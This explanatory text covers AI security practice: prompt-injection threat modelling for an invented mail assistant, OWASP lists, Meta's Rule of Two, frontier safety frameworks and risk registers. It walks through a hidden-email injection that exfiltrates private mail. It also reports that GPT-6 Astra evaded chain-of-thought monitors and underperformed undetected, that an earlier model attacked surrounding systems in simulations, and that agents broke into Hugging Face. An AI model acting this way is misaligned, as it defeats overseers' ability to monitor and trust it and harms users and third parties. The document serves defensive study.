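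The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes short ranked lists of security risks. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 order for products built on language models. Prompt injection comes first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply chain risks, and data and model poisoning. The remaining five are unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the indexes that models search, and careless handling of a model's output. Marshall and colleagues would have ranked data poisoning first rather than fifth, although their list covers a different range of products.

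More than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies contributed to OWASP's separate list for agents, according to OWASP (2025). FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* reproduces categories from the list, including memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and exploitation of people's trust in an agent. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) describes another category, rogue agents, as compromised agents that act against their original purpose.

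Two of these categories add threats that the mail assistant's team could easily have overlooked. An instruction in Monday's email might end up in the assistant's memory and take effect on Friday, after the user has deleted the email. And a user may approve a bad message because the assistant has been right all week and gives a plausible explanation for it.

A team can also sort attacks by the access they require. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* groups the attacks that someone can carry out just by giving a finished system carefully chosen input. Anyone who knows the user's email address can attack the mail assistant this way.

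Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) has a wider purpose than these lists. Google presents it alongside its Frontier Safety Framework as a way to manage newer risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. OpenAI lists SAIF among the established frameworks whose owners are extending them to cover agents. A framework like this is more useful for organising a company's security programme than for finding threats on a diagram.

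### From a stranger's email to a leak

Suppose a stranger emails the user what looks like an ordinary delivery notice but contains a hidden passage addressed to the assistant, perhaps in white letters on a white background. When the user asks the assistant to deal with the morning's email, it reads the notice, treats the hidden passage as part of its instructions, searches older messages for something valuable and sends what it finds to the stranger.

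OpenAI advises teams to trace this kind of path from untrusted text to a harmful action, then find the independent safeguard that limits the result. Each step of the leak depends on the one before, so blocking any of the first five would keep the private mail from reaching the stranger.

| Step | Safeguard that would break it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's email reaches the assistant | The assistant handles mail only from verified contacts | Mail from a contact whose account somebody has hijacked |
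| The harness passes the hidden passage to the model | A filter removes invisible text and checks the rest for instructions | An instruction in wording that the filter doesn't recognise |
| The model treats the passage as an instruction | Training, and labels that mark the email as quoted material | A passage that the model follows anyway |
| The assistant searches older mail | The harness gives access only to the messages that the task needs | Secrets in this morning's mail |
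| The assistant sends the result to the stranger | The sending tool holds mail to unlisted addresses until the user has approved the recipient and the text | A message that the user approves without reading |
| Nobody notices, and the leak continues | Alerts for unusual sending, and a quick way to cut off the assistant's access | Whatever left before the alert |

The filter and the model's training both depend on recognising an attack, and an attacker can keep trying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter catches 99 per cent of hostile emails. If a stranger sends 200 differently worded ones, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a filter that catches one email will probably catch others like it. Still, a 99 per cent catch rate is poor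 protection against someone who can easily send hundreds of emails.

The limit on access to older mail and the hold on outgoing messages work differently, because ordinary code enforces them. If the harness has fetched only this morning's messages and has no permission to fetch more, no wording in an email can give the model last year's tax return. OpenAI illustrates the same idea with a coding agent that finds a hostile instruction to disable a security test. The agent may waste time trying to obey, but other controls keep the change out of the finished product.

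The team also has to check for other ways information can leave. If the assistant can open any web address, the model can compose an address on the stranger's site that contains private text. The stranger's server records the request, so the text leaks even if the sending tool isn't used. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) deals with this in its travel assistant example by allowing only addresses that trusted sources have returned, not ones the agent has constructed itself.

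### Can anyone reliably prevent prompt injection?

The 2026 guidance on building AI products is based on the assumption that prompt injection will sometimes succeed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP considers it most effective to design the surrounding system as if an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary. In OWASP (2026), Steve Wilson, founder of the list for language-model applications, calls for enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do. OpenAI describes instructions to the model as a weak defence on their own.

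Google reports that Gemini 3 resists prompt injection better than its earlier models, but the company still surrounds Chrome's agent with other protections. While the agent is active, a separate classifier checks every page for hidden instructions, and another control restricts the agent to data related to the task. These are in addition to the second model that checks proposed actions and the confirmation for payments. This many protections suggest that the model still can't reliably tell an instruction from a quotation.

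Surprisingly few prompt injection attacks are known. Infosecurity Magazine notes that prompt injection would not make OWASP's top ten if recorded incidents alone decided the ranking. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop it, so that few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if victims seldom noticed a leak or if criminals still had easier ways to steal mail. Incident counts are therefore a poor guide to how often an attack would work on the mail assistant, and its team would learn more from testing.

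Excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third in 2026, has stronger support. According to Michael Bargury, whose security company Zenity supports the OWASP project, expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. Bargury has a commercial interest because he sells security for agents, but his conclusion fits the rest of the evidence. A team can limit what the model is able to do even if it can't be sure the model will resist every hostile email.

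### The Rule of Two and its price

Meta turned this reasoning into a design rule in October 2025. It drew on a similarly named policy for Chromium, the open-source browser project, and on what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
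- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not run without a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta presents the rule as a temporary measure until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

The mail assistant's first design has all three properties. Meta's main example, an invented product called Email-Bot, is very similar. The assistant's team can remove any one of the properties, but doing so makes the product less useful.

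If the assistant took no untrusted input, it would read messages only from people the user trusts. It could arrange lunch with a colleague but could not answer a new customer, and answering new customers may be a small business's main reason to buy it. The restriction is also harder to enforce than it looks, because a trusted colleague may forward a newsletter written by a stranger, whose text then arrives under the colleague's name.

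Without private data, the assistant could read the web and fill in forms but could not see the mailbox, so it would be pointless as a mail assistant. The restriction does suit a research tool, which Meta suggests running in a browser that is not logged in to anything.

The third choice is to restrict sending. The assistant can read all mail and write drafts, but it needs the user's approval to send to anyone who isn't on a trusted list. This keeps most of the product's value, although users who wanted their email answered overnight will still have drafts to approve in the morning. Meta concedes that the rule fits badly with agents that work in the background, where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. It hopes that other AI systems might eventually give some of the approvals. A supervising model that reads the same hostile email could also be fooled, so the team would have to test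 it as carefully as the assistant.

An agent's properties can also change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first uses the internet without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The mail assistant could likewise research a supplier on the web and then look up old correspondence with that supplier. Its ability to communicate would have to stay off for the rest of the session, because the text of the web pages would still be in the model's context.

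Meta defines a new session as one with a fresh context window, so the model starts without the earlier text. But the mail assistant's memory carries notes from one session into the next. If the assistant saves a sentence from a stranger's email on Monday, a session on Friday that reads no new mail still contains untrusted input. The team should either have the assistant save only what the user has typed or treat its memory as untrusted.

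Even a product that follows the rule can do harm. The assistant may still send the salary to the wrong Anna if both Annas are on the trusted list. A hostile email can also make the assistant give the user a false summary, which doesn't require sending anything. Meta lists agents' mistakes and misleading answers among the problems that the rule doesn't solve, and calls the rule a supplement to giving software only the access it needs. OpenAI similarly notes that when an agent reads customer records and drafts replies, approval before sending doesn't undo the reading, and the data might still escape by another route.

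The team chooses to restrict sending. It also limits each task to the messages it needs, stops the assistant from opening web addresses that the model has composed, and saves only the user's own words to memory. With these changes, a stranger who exploits the sending tool should usually be able to produce only a bad draft, which the user still has to approve.

### Checking the work and handing it on

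For each threat, the team can reduce the risk, remove it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Shostack puts reduction first because teams often respond by adding a feature or a control, but removal may be simpler. In his example, a company that collects pictures of identity documents at sign-up and never uses them again can avoid having to protect them by not collecting them. A team that accepts a risk should give a reason that a later reader can judge. Embrace The Red accepted the risk that someone might copy the husky model, because the author would have published it anyway if the file had not been too large to upload.

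The last question is whether the team did a good job. At first, answering it meant checking mechanically that a diagram existed and that the team had found threats. Shostack later added checks that the team had recorded the problems and fixed them. He now also asks whether the work was effective and efficient, and suggests tracking whether the problems found in security tests and incident reports become fewer or less severe over time. That record doesn't exist before a launch, so the team has to test its threat model directly.

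To check the mail assistant's diagram, someone who did not draw it could run the product for a day and compare its network traffic with the diagram. Any connection missing from the diagram is a part of the product that nobody has analysed. OpenAI recommends testing with hostile instructions inside otherwise useful material, so the testers should hide theirs in a realistic invoice that the assistant has good reason to read. They should then check for themselves whether the assistant leaked any private mail, rather than rely on its report.

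OpenAI also wants a threat model to name the changes that require a new review. The team can reuse the changes that send a product back to intake. Embrace The Red warns that something a team considered mitigated yesterday may no longer be today.

The team now gives its findings to the people who keep the risk register, who will rate them, starting with the leak of private mail. Each finding includes a proposed response and the remaining work. Two findings, the confusion between contacts and the fraudulent letters, are not attacks on the assistant, but they go through the same review.

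| Finding | Proposed response | Still to do before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in an email or web page cause a leak of private mail | Reduce: approval for unlisted recipients, access by task, no web addresses composed by the model | Test the whole path, including exits other than the sending tool |
| A stranger's instruction stays in memory and takes effect later | Reduce: save only what the user typed | Try to get a stranger's text into memory |
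| The assistant trusts a forged sender | Reduce: check the address and show the result | Test with names that match real contacts |
| An intruder changes an address in memory | Reduce: restrict access and confirm changed addresses | Check who can write to the store |
| A user disputes a message, and the log can't settle it | Reduce: record the request, proposed action and approval | Reconstruct a test case from the log alone |
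| One customer's notes appear in another's reply | Reduce: keep separate stores | Try to read across accounts |
| Automatic replies run in a loop | Reduce: limit replies per conversation | Connect two assistants and leave them overnight |
| A calendar plug-in can send mail | Remove: give it a token that can only read the calendar | Confirm that sending fails |
| False feedback teaches the assistant to hide warnings | Remove: no training on user feedback in the first release | Review again before any such training starts |
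| The model reveals private text from its training data | Remove for customers' mail: do not train on it | Ask the supplier about the data it used |
| Someone copies the model through mass queries | Reduce and partly transfer: limit queries and settle liability with the supplier | Agree the contract terms |
| The assistant confuses two contacts with the same name | Reduce: show the full address in the approval screen | Test whether users notice a wrong recipient |
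| A customer sends fraudulent letters in a bank's name | Reduce: limit bulk sending and block known forms of fraud | Have the safety team test the limits |

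## How is a model assessed when the model itself could cause severe harm?

The mail assistant's threat model mostly covered what a stranger could do to its user. When a company releases a frontier model, its reviewers also ask what the model would let an attacker do to other people, and what the model might do on its own. A model that can find unknown flaws in hospital software is dangerous even if nobody can trick it and every product built on it has sensible permissions.

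Many AI companies explain how they will handle models that could cause severe harm in a frontier safety policy. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve examples. These policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards.

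OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's own approach to severe risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applies parts of it to legal requirements in California and the EU. The newer document describes the whole assessment, so it is a good worked example.

### From a harm scenario to a threshold

Reviewers start with a harm scenario. The governance framework covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A fraud that takes $1,000 from each of a million people would total $1 billion, but reviewers would have to decide whether it was a single incident.

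Suppose the scenario is an attack that shuts down the computers of every hospital in a region. The reviewers next ask who might carry it out. A government's hacking unit may already have the skills, in which case the model adds little. A small criminal group may have the motive but nobody who can find new flaws in well-protected software. The reviewers therefore test the model for the capability the group lacks. If the group's main difficulty were instead collecting the ransom without getting caught, a model that excels at finding flaws would increase the risk by less than reviewers would expect from its test scores.

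The framework sorts cyber ability into three tiers. The last column of the table puts each one in practical terms.

| Tier | What the model can do | What changes for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help equivalent to public sources, or material technical help with known methods of attack | Saves time on attacks that people already know how to carry out |
| 2 | Removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | A small group can work on the scale of a much larger one |
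| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | The attacker needs little beyond a goal, the model and some tools |

The description of tier 3 is almost word for word the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could create new routes. Neither level prohibits release, but a High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A Critical model also needs them during development, presumably because it could do damage, or someone could steal it, before launch.

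Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no measures against it. OpenAI uses "Critical" only for the higher of its two thresholds, while Google DeepMind uses it for all of its levels, so two models that have both reached a "critical" level may have quite different abilities. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a US think tank, credits OpenAI with unusually full disclosure about its latest model. But it points out that OpenAI wrote the scale and made the assessment, so nobody outside the company can say how its Critical level compares with another developer's.

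### What a test can rule out

Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the results with levels set in advance. It treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better tools or prompts may later get more out of the same model. For example, a model might miss a flaw in an hour of testing but find it a month later, when given specialised software and a week to work.

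Safety training can also make a model look less able than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model, describes a biology test on which Astra scored 63 per cent and experts scored 80 per cent. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 per cent. Astra's real ability on the test presumably lies between 63 and 90 per cent, and OpenAI used the higher figure to be cautious.

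Test results can also overstate a model's ability. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop working attacks from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that test material might have been in the training data, a problem known as contamination, so it built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. In a biology test, early versions of the model used the name of a setting in the test software to work out how many answers were correct. OpenAI is retiring that test.

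The governance framework says some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. The first claim is hard to reconcile with treating test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. A low score then rules out very little unless it is far enough below the threshold to allow for better tools and prompts. The framework calls for "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't say how wide they should be. It does say that OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when the company could not rule that out.

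### Harm without an attacker

The framework also covers loss of control, which it defines as people's inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This includes a model acting alone in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did the same. The framework again sets three tiers. A tier 1 model deceives only in narrow situations where someone has prompted it to. A tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade monitoring. A tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

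The reasoning from the hospital example works less well when the model itself could cause the harm. There is no criminal group relying on the model for a skill it lacks, and closing a customer's account achieves nothing. Reviewers therefore have to study what the model tends to do as well as what it can do.

A developer can give the model a chance to cause harm in a simulation and see whether it takes it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test the agents had been taking and put them in a simulated environment where a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted this in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did.

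That is a large improvement, but a result of zero does not rule out misbehaviour. A model that misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The tested model might also have recognised the test. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a note to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

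To catch a model misbehaving in use, OpenAI relies partly on software that reads its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers or acts. The system card reports that this monitoring has become less dependable. Astra can control what it writes there better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded on sabotage tasks, and it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected.

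The second ability could also undermine the capability tests, since a model that hides its skill could appear to be below a threshold it has already crossed. OpenAI saw this mainly when it told Astra to evade the monitors, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. But although OpenAI now has better evidence that Astra behaves well, one of its main ways of catching bad behaviour has become weaker.

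### How OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in its then-unreleased model Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The assessment was preliminary and not yet a classification, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained. OpenAI nevertheless paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began to monitor all uses of Astra as an agent.

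OpenAI was right to tighten controls before it was certain, because otherwise its staff would have spent several more weeks running a possibly Critical model under weaker ones. The announcement also shows a weakness of thresholds that apply during development, because the company discovered the capability only once the model had it. To have safeguards in place beforehand, reviewers would need to forecast what a training run may produce.

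On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold until 28 August. OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face attack and the findings about Astra as reasons, so the threshold alone doesn't explain the slowdown.

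The new monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent or so to the computing it covered. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An hour could therefore pass before anyone stops the model, which is a long time if it is already attacking another company's computers.

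There was also a dispute about who was doing this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. In tests led by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company also judged that its safeguards against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model were now good enough for release.

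Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the release began two days later with a limited set of organisations, followed by paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers "in the coming days". The standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. At first only a small group of testers could use the model for such work, and OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later. The company acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the restriction also stops some agencies and businesses from finding and fixing their own flaws. A hospital's security team, for example, might be unable to use Astra to find a flaw before a criminal does.

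OpenAI's figures suggest why it didn't rely on refusals alone. In its tests with jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of forbidden cyber requests and Astra refused 91.5 per cent, so the share that got through fell almost fivefold, to 8.5 per cent. But an attacker can keep trying, as with the mail assistant's filter, and ten independent attempts would get past Astra at least once 59 per cent of the time. The other safeguards, such as filters and restrictions on risky accounts, therefore matter a great deal.

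The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI concluded that Astra's did. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already objected in April 2025 that the framework's sections on safeguards generally did not state how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so the framework wasn't much of a commitment. The Astra release supports this objection, because the threshold made OpenAI act quickly in August, but the decision to release in September had no comparable standard that an outsider could check.

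### Justifications and safety cases

Under the governance framework, OpenAI may deploy a model if the residual risk is acceptable, but it must write down why and include the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. For a model like Astra, reviewers might write that the risk is acceptable because only approved testers can use its advanced cyber functions. That justification would fail if somebody stole the model or published a jailbreak that unlocked those functions for everyone.

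Under the framework, events such as further training, new connections to other systems and serious incidents could undermine a justification. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report that contains its risk assessment. It won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This exception is odd if customers will keep using the old model.

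A safety case requires more from its writers. Reviewers writing one for the release of a model like Astra with restricted cyber functions would have to show that ordinary users can't get advanced help with attacks, that approved testers won't misuse the model and that nobody can steal it. They would also have to show that the model won't attack anyone on its own, or that staff would stop it in time.

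Each of these claims needs its own evidence, so a reader can see where the evidence is thin. The last claim would rest on the tests in which Astra ignored tempting targets and on the monitoring of its reasoning. The finding that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors would have to appear next to that evidence, whereas in a long report of test results it could be many pages away from the claim it weakens.

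In September 2026 OpenAI argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally to the standard of a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would have applied to Astra well before its release. But a well-organised argument can make weak evidence look stronger, so someone who didn't write the safety case should try to refute it.

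### Can anyone put a probability on it?

Some risk models also include a probability for each step of a scenario. According to the governance framework, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. Its work on harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, is at an early stage, and it thinks monitoring after release may suit that risk better than testing beforehand.

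Critics can reasonably object that such probabilities are too uncertain to decide anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 to 1,000 groups a year try to use a model for a severe cyberattack. Each has a 0.1 to 10 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards, and a group that gets past them has a 0.1 to 10 per cent chance of causing severe harm. Multiplying the lowest figures gives one severe attack in 100,000 years, and multiplying the highest gives ten a year. Past cases can't narrow the range much, because models with these abilities are new. An executive who sees only the middle of that range, about one attack a century, will think the reviewers know far more than they do.

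The estimate can still help to compare safeguards. If a better filter halves each group's chance of getting through, it halves the expected number of attacks, even if the other figures are wrong. The calculation also shows where research would be most useful, such as finding out how often attackers get past the safeguards. A company that refuses to estimate the risk still makes a judgement about it when it releases the model, but doesn't record that judgement.

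Even comparisons are unreliable if safeguards fail together. Two filters that each stop 99 per cent of attacks would let through one in 10,000 if they were independent, but a single jailbreak might defeat both. Probabilities are therefore useful for choosing between safeguards and for exposing assumptions, but at present they can't show that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI relies on "a holistic judgment" of the evidence even to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Relying on judgment is probably unavoidable for now, and it makes the written reasons more important.

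### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI promised in its August post to revise the Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the rewrite was in progress and that much of the existing document dated from 2023. As of 4 December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version, so the April 2025 version is still the latest. The company's November post on managing risk describes newer practices, such as safety cases, but does not replace the framework.

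According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed at the start of December that AI companies share a set of capability limits. Companies would have to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to exceed a limit. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text.

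Using perplexity doesn't require anyone to invent a harm scenario first, but it is a much weaker guide than the present cyber tiers to what an attacker could do with a model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI suggests that the first limit focus on whether people can still monitor the models, an area where Astra did worse than its predecessor. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits.

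## How are findings scored and tracked in a risk register?

The threat model of the mail assistant produced thirteen findings, each with a proposed response and some work still to do. The team uses the risk register to record how serious each finding is, who promised to deal with it and whether anyone checked the result. An executive who reviews the findings six months later will want these details about the mail leak, for example.

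### An entry for the mail leak

A useful entry states the cause, the event and the consequence separately. Quinn and colleagues complain that many organisations record worries such as "I'm worried about floods", which nobody can analyse without more detail. In their better version, a hurricane causes a storm surge that floods the data centre, damages several file servers and costs the business revenue. "Prompt injection" would be just as vague in the mail assistant's register, because it could mean a leaked tax return or a rude reply to a newsletter.

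Separating the parts also shows what each safeguard does. The approval screen makes the event less likely and the limit on access to older mail makes the consequence smaller, but neither changes the cause.

The entry also needs ratings. A common method is to place each risk in one of five numbered bands for likelihood and one of five for impact, then multiply the two numbers to get a score from 1 to 25. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), written for teams that build, buy or run AI products, uses this method. The mail assistant's company uses the bands below. These bands and all the figures for the mail assistant that follow are invented.

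| Band | Likelihood in a year | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $10,000 |
| 2 | 1–10% | $10,000–$100,000 |
| 3 | 10–40% | $100,000–$1 million |
| 4 | 40–80% | $1 million–$10 million |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over $10 million |

Under the company's rules, a score above 9 blocks the launch, and a score from 5 to 9 needs an executive's signature. The team opens the entry before it has built any of the safeguards.

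| Field | Entry on 11 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Cause | Anyone can email the user, and the model may follow instructions in an email |
| Event | A stranger's email makes the assistant send private mail to the stranger |
| Consequence | Users lose private information; the company pays for an investigation, contacts everyone affected and loses customers |
| Rating before safeguards | Likelihood 5, impact 4, score 20 |
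| Treatment | Reduce: approval for unlisted recipients, access limited to the task, no web addresses composed by the model |
| Expected rating after safeguards | Likelihood 3, impact 3, score 9 |
| Owner | Helen Marsh, engineering lead |
| Due date | 19 February 2027 |
| Evidence | None yet; test of the whole path planned |
| Status | Open, blocks launch |
| Review trigger | A new model, a new permission, a wider release or a confirmed leak |

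The consequence includes the loss of customers as well as the cost of the investigation. Quinn and colleagues warn that an estimate that omits such secondary losses will be too low and may lead the organisation to choose the wrong response.

The sample template has twelve fields. One is the cost of the response, which helps when one budget has to cover several risks. The template puts deadlines and the next assessment date in a separate, more detailed record. For a launch, both belong in the main entry, because an executive reading thirteen entries before a meeting may never open the detailed records.

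One person owns the entry, even though several people will do the work. If "the security team" owned it, each member could reasonably assume somebody else was arranging the test.

### From opening to closure

Quinn and colleagues advise organisations starting a risk programme to deal with obvious problems without waiting for a finished register. If an engineer can give the calendar plug-in its own token this afternoon, she should do so and record the fix afterwards.

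The mail leak takes longer. By 3 February the team has built the safeguards, and testers send 1,000 hostile emails to volunteers using the assistant. Private mail leaks in ten cases, or 1 per cent. An engineer looks up 1 per cent in the table, enters likelihood band 2 and impact band 3, and gets a score of 6, so the entry seems ready for a signature.

But the test measured the chance that one email succeeds, while the bands describe the chance of at least one leak in a year. The security team expects users of the first release to receive about 100 such emails a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one leak is about 63 per cent. The likelihood therefore belongs in band 4, which makes the score 12 and blocks the launch.

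With only 100 test emails, the team would have had a 37 per cent chance of seeing no leak, so the evidence field should give the number of attempts as well as the number of failures.

The testers find that most of the ten leaks happened because the approval screen displayed only the first lines of each message, and the stolen text was further down. The team changes the screen so that it highlights anything copied from another email. In a second test, on 17 February, two emails out of 1,000 succeed. The estimated chance of a leak in a year falls to 18 per cent (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰) and the score falls to 9. The company can now consider accepting the risk.

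Joan Whitlock, the chief product officer, signs the acceptance on 23 February. In it, she accepts an estimated 18 per cent chance a year of a leak costing up to $1 million, for a first release to 2,000 users, until 31 May 2027. Her stated reasons are that removing the ability to send would defeat the product's purpose and that the safeguards have cut the risk as far as the team knows how.

A named signatory matters because "management accepted the risk" leaves nobody to ask about it later. The signatory, Whitlock, is also a different person from the owner, Marsh. Quinn and colleagues distinguish responsibility from accountability, noting that a US federal agency might make a system's owner responsible for its risks but an authorising official accountable for them. Here, Marsh has to keep the safeguards working, and Whitlock has to answer for the decision to launch with the remaining risk.

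The limit on the release matters as much as the date. If the company later opened the assistant to everyone and users received 1,000 hostile emails a year, the chance of at least one leak would rise to 86 per cent, even with the same software. A risk acceptance that set no limit on the release would appear to cover this wider release too.

Quinn and colleagues say an organisation should accept only risks within its tolerance, a specific limit derived from a broader statement of appetite. In their example, an appetite for email that works "during the large majority" of the day becomes a tolerance of at most five minutes' interruption in core hours. On this view, a company has to reduce, avoid or partly transfer any risk above its tolerance, even if an executive is willing to sign for it. Buying insurance transfers only part of the risk, since it could pay for the investigation of a mail leak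 but wouldn't restore customers' trust.

The safeguards may also create new risks. Quinn and colleagues give the example of an extra login step that makes a system safer but slows down its users. The mail assistant's approval screen may tire users until they approve everything, so the owner should track how long they take to press the button. If the median time falls to half a second, the 18 per cent estimate no longer holds.

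On 31 May, Whitlock can renew the acceptance with new evidence, ask for more safeguards or turn off sending. If she does nothing, the acceptance lapses and the entry again counts as an unaccepted risk. The company should decide before launch what happens after a lapse, because nobody will want to disable a popular feature just because an acceptance has expired.

The entry can close if the risk no longer exists, for example because the company removes the assistant's ability to send. It can also close if the safeguards have kept the risk low for long enough. Quinn and colleagues recommend an annual review to move such entries to an archive, ideally with data to justify the move, and further checks of the archive for risks that have returned. If a new team restores automatic sending two years later, it could learn about the leak from the old entry.

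### Bugs and Microsoft's bug bar

A bug tracker, which lists defects for engineers to fix, doesn't replace a risk register, because fixing every known bug doesn't remove the risk. Suppose the tracker lists three defects behind the mail leak: the filter misses white text, the approval screen cuts off long messages, and an image link can carry text out of the system. After the team fixes and closes all three, the register entry stays open because the next hostile email may use a method that nobody has reported. The entry should link to the three defects as evidence of what the team has done.

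Most bugs, such as a button that overlaps the edge of the screen, don't belong in the register. Security bugs that an engineer closes as "won't fix" are the dangerous ones. The engineer may have sensible reasons, but has in effect accepted a risk on the company's behalf, probably without the authority to do so. A simple precaution is to require a register entry before anyone can close a security bug unfixed.

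Microsoft rates the severity of security bugs using published classifications, which it also calls "bug bars". Microsoft (2023) added one for AI systems to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common framework for discussing flaws in these systems. Staff look up the type of flaw and what an attacker can do with it, and also consider how easy it is to exploit, but they don't estimate a yearly probability.

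Applied to the mail assistant, Microsoft's classification for AI systems would give roughly these results:

| Flaw | Severity |
|---|---|
| A hidden instruction leaks a user's mail without any action by the user | Critical |
| The same leak, but the user has to click at least once | Important |
| False feedback makes the assistant hide bank warnings from everyone | Critical |
| False feedback affects only the attacker's own inbox | Low |
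| The model reveals confidential mail from its training data | Important |
| A user gets the assistant to reveal the company's instructions | Not in scope |

The lookup is quick and consistent, but in the second row the approval screen lowers the severity of the leak from Critical to Important even if users approve every message without reading it. Microsoft's older classification for Windows explicitly allows something similar. For flaws that let an attacker take over a user's computer, a warning can lower the severity whatever its quality, because the test is "just that a prompt of some form exists". The risk register has to record what the rating leaves out, in this case how often the volunteers approved a leak.

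Under the Windows classification, following a link in an email is too ordinary to count as "extensive" user action, so it doesn't reduce the severity of such a takeover. The AI classification, by contrast, lowers the severity of a leak that requires a single click. The two documents deal with different kinds of harm, but the mail assistant's team could sensibly use the stricter Windows test and not lower the severity for clicks that users make out of habit.

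Another Windows rule is useful for agents. If a flaw combines with the software's intended behaviour to produce a worse result, it gets the rating for that result. The mail assistant is meant to read and send mail, so a minor-looking flaw that lets a stranger's sentence past the filter should get the rating for a leak.

Severity levels also change. In their 2019 guidance, Marshall and colleagues rated recovering private training data as Important by default, but Critical if the data was sensitive or personal. Under the newer classification, reconstructing training records rates no higher than Important. A register entry should therefore name the version of the scale it uses, or a later reader may think the risk has fallen.

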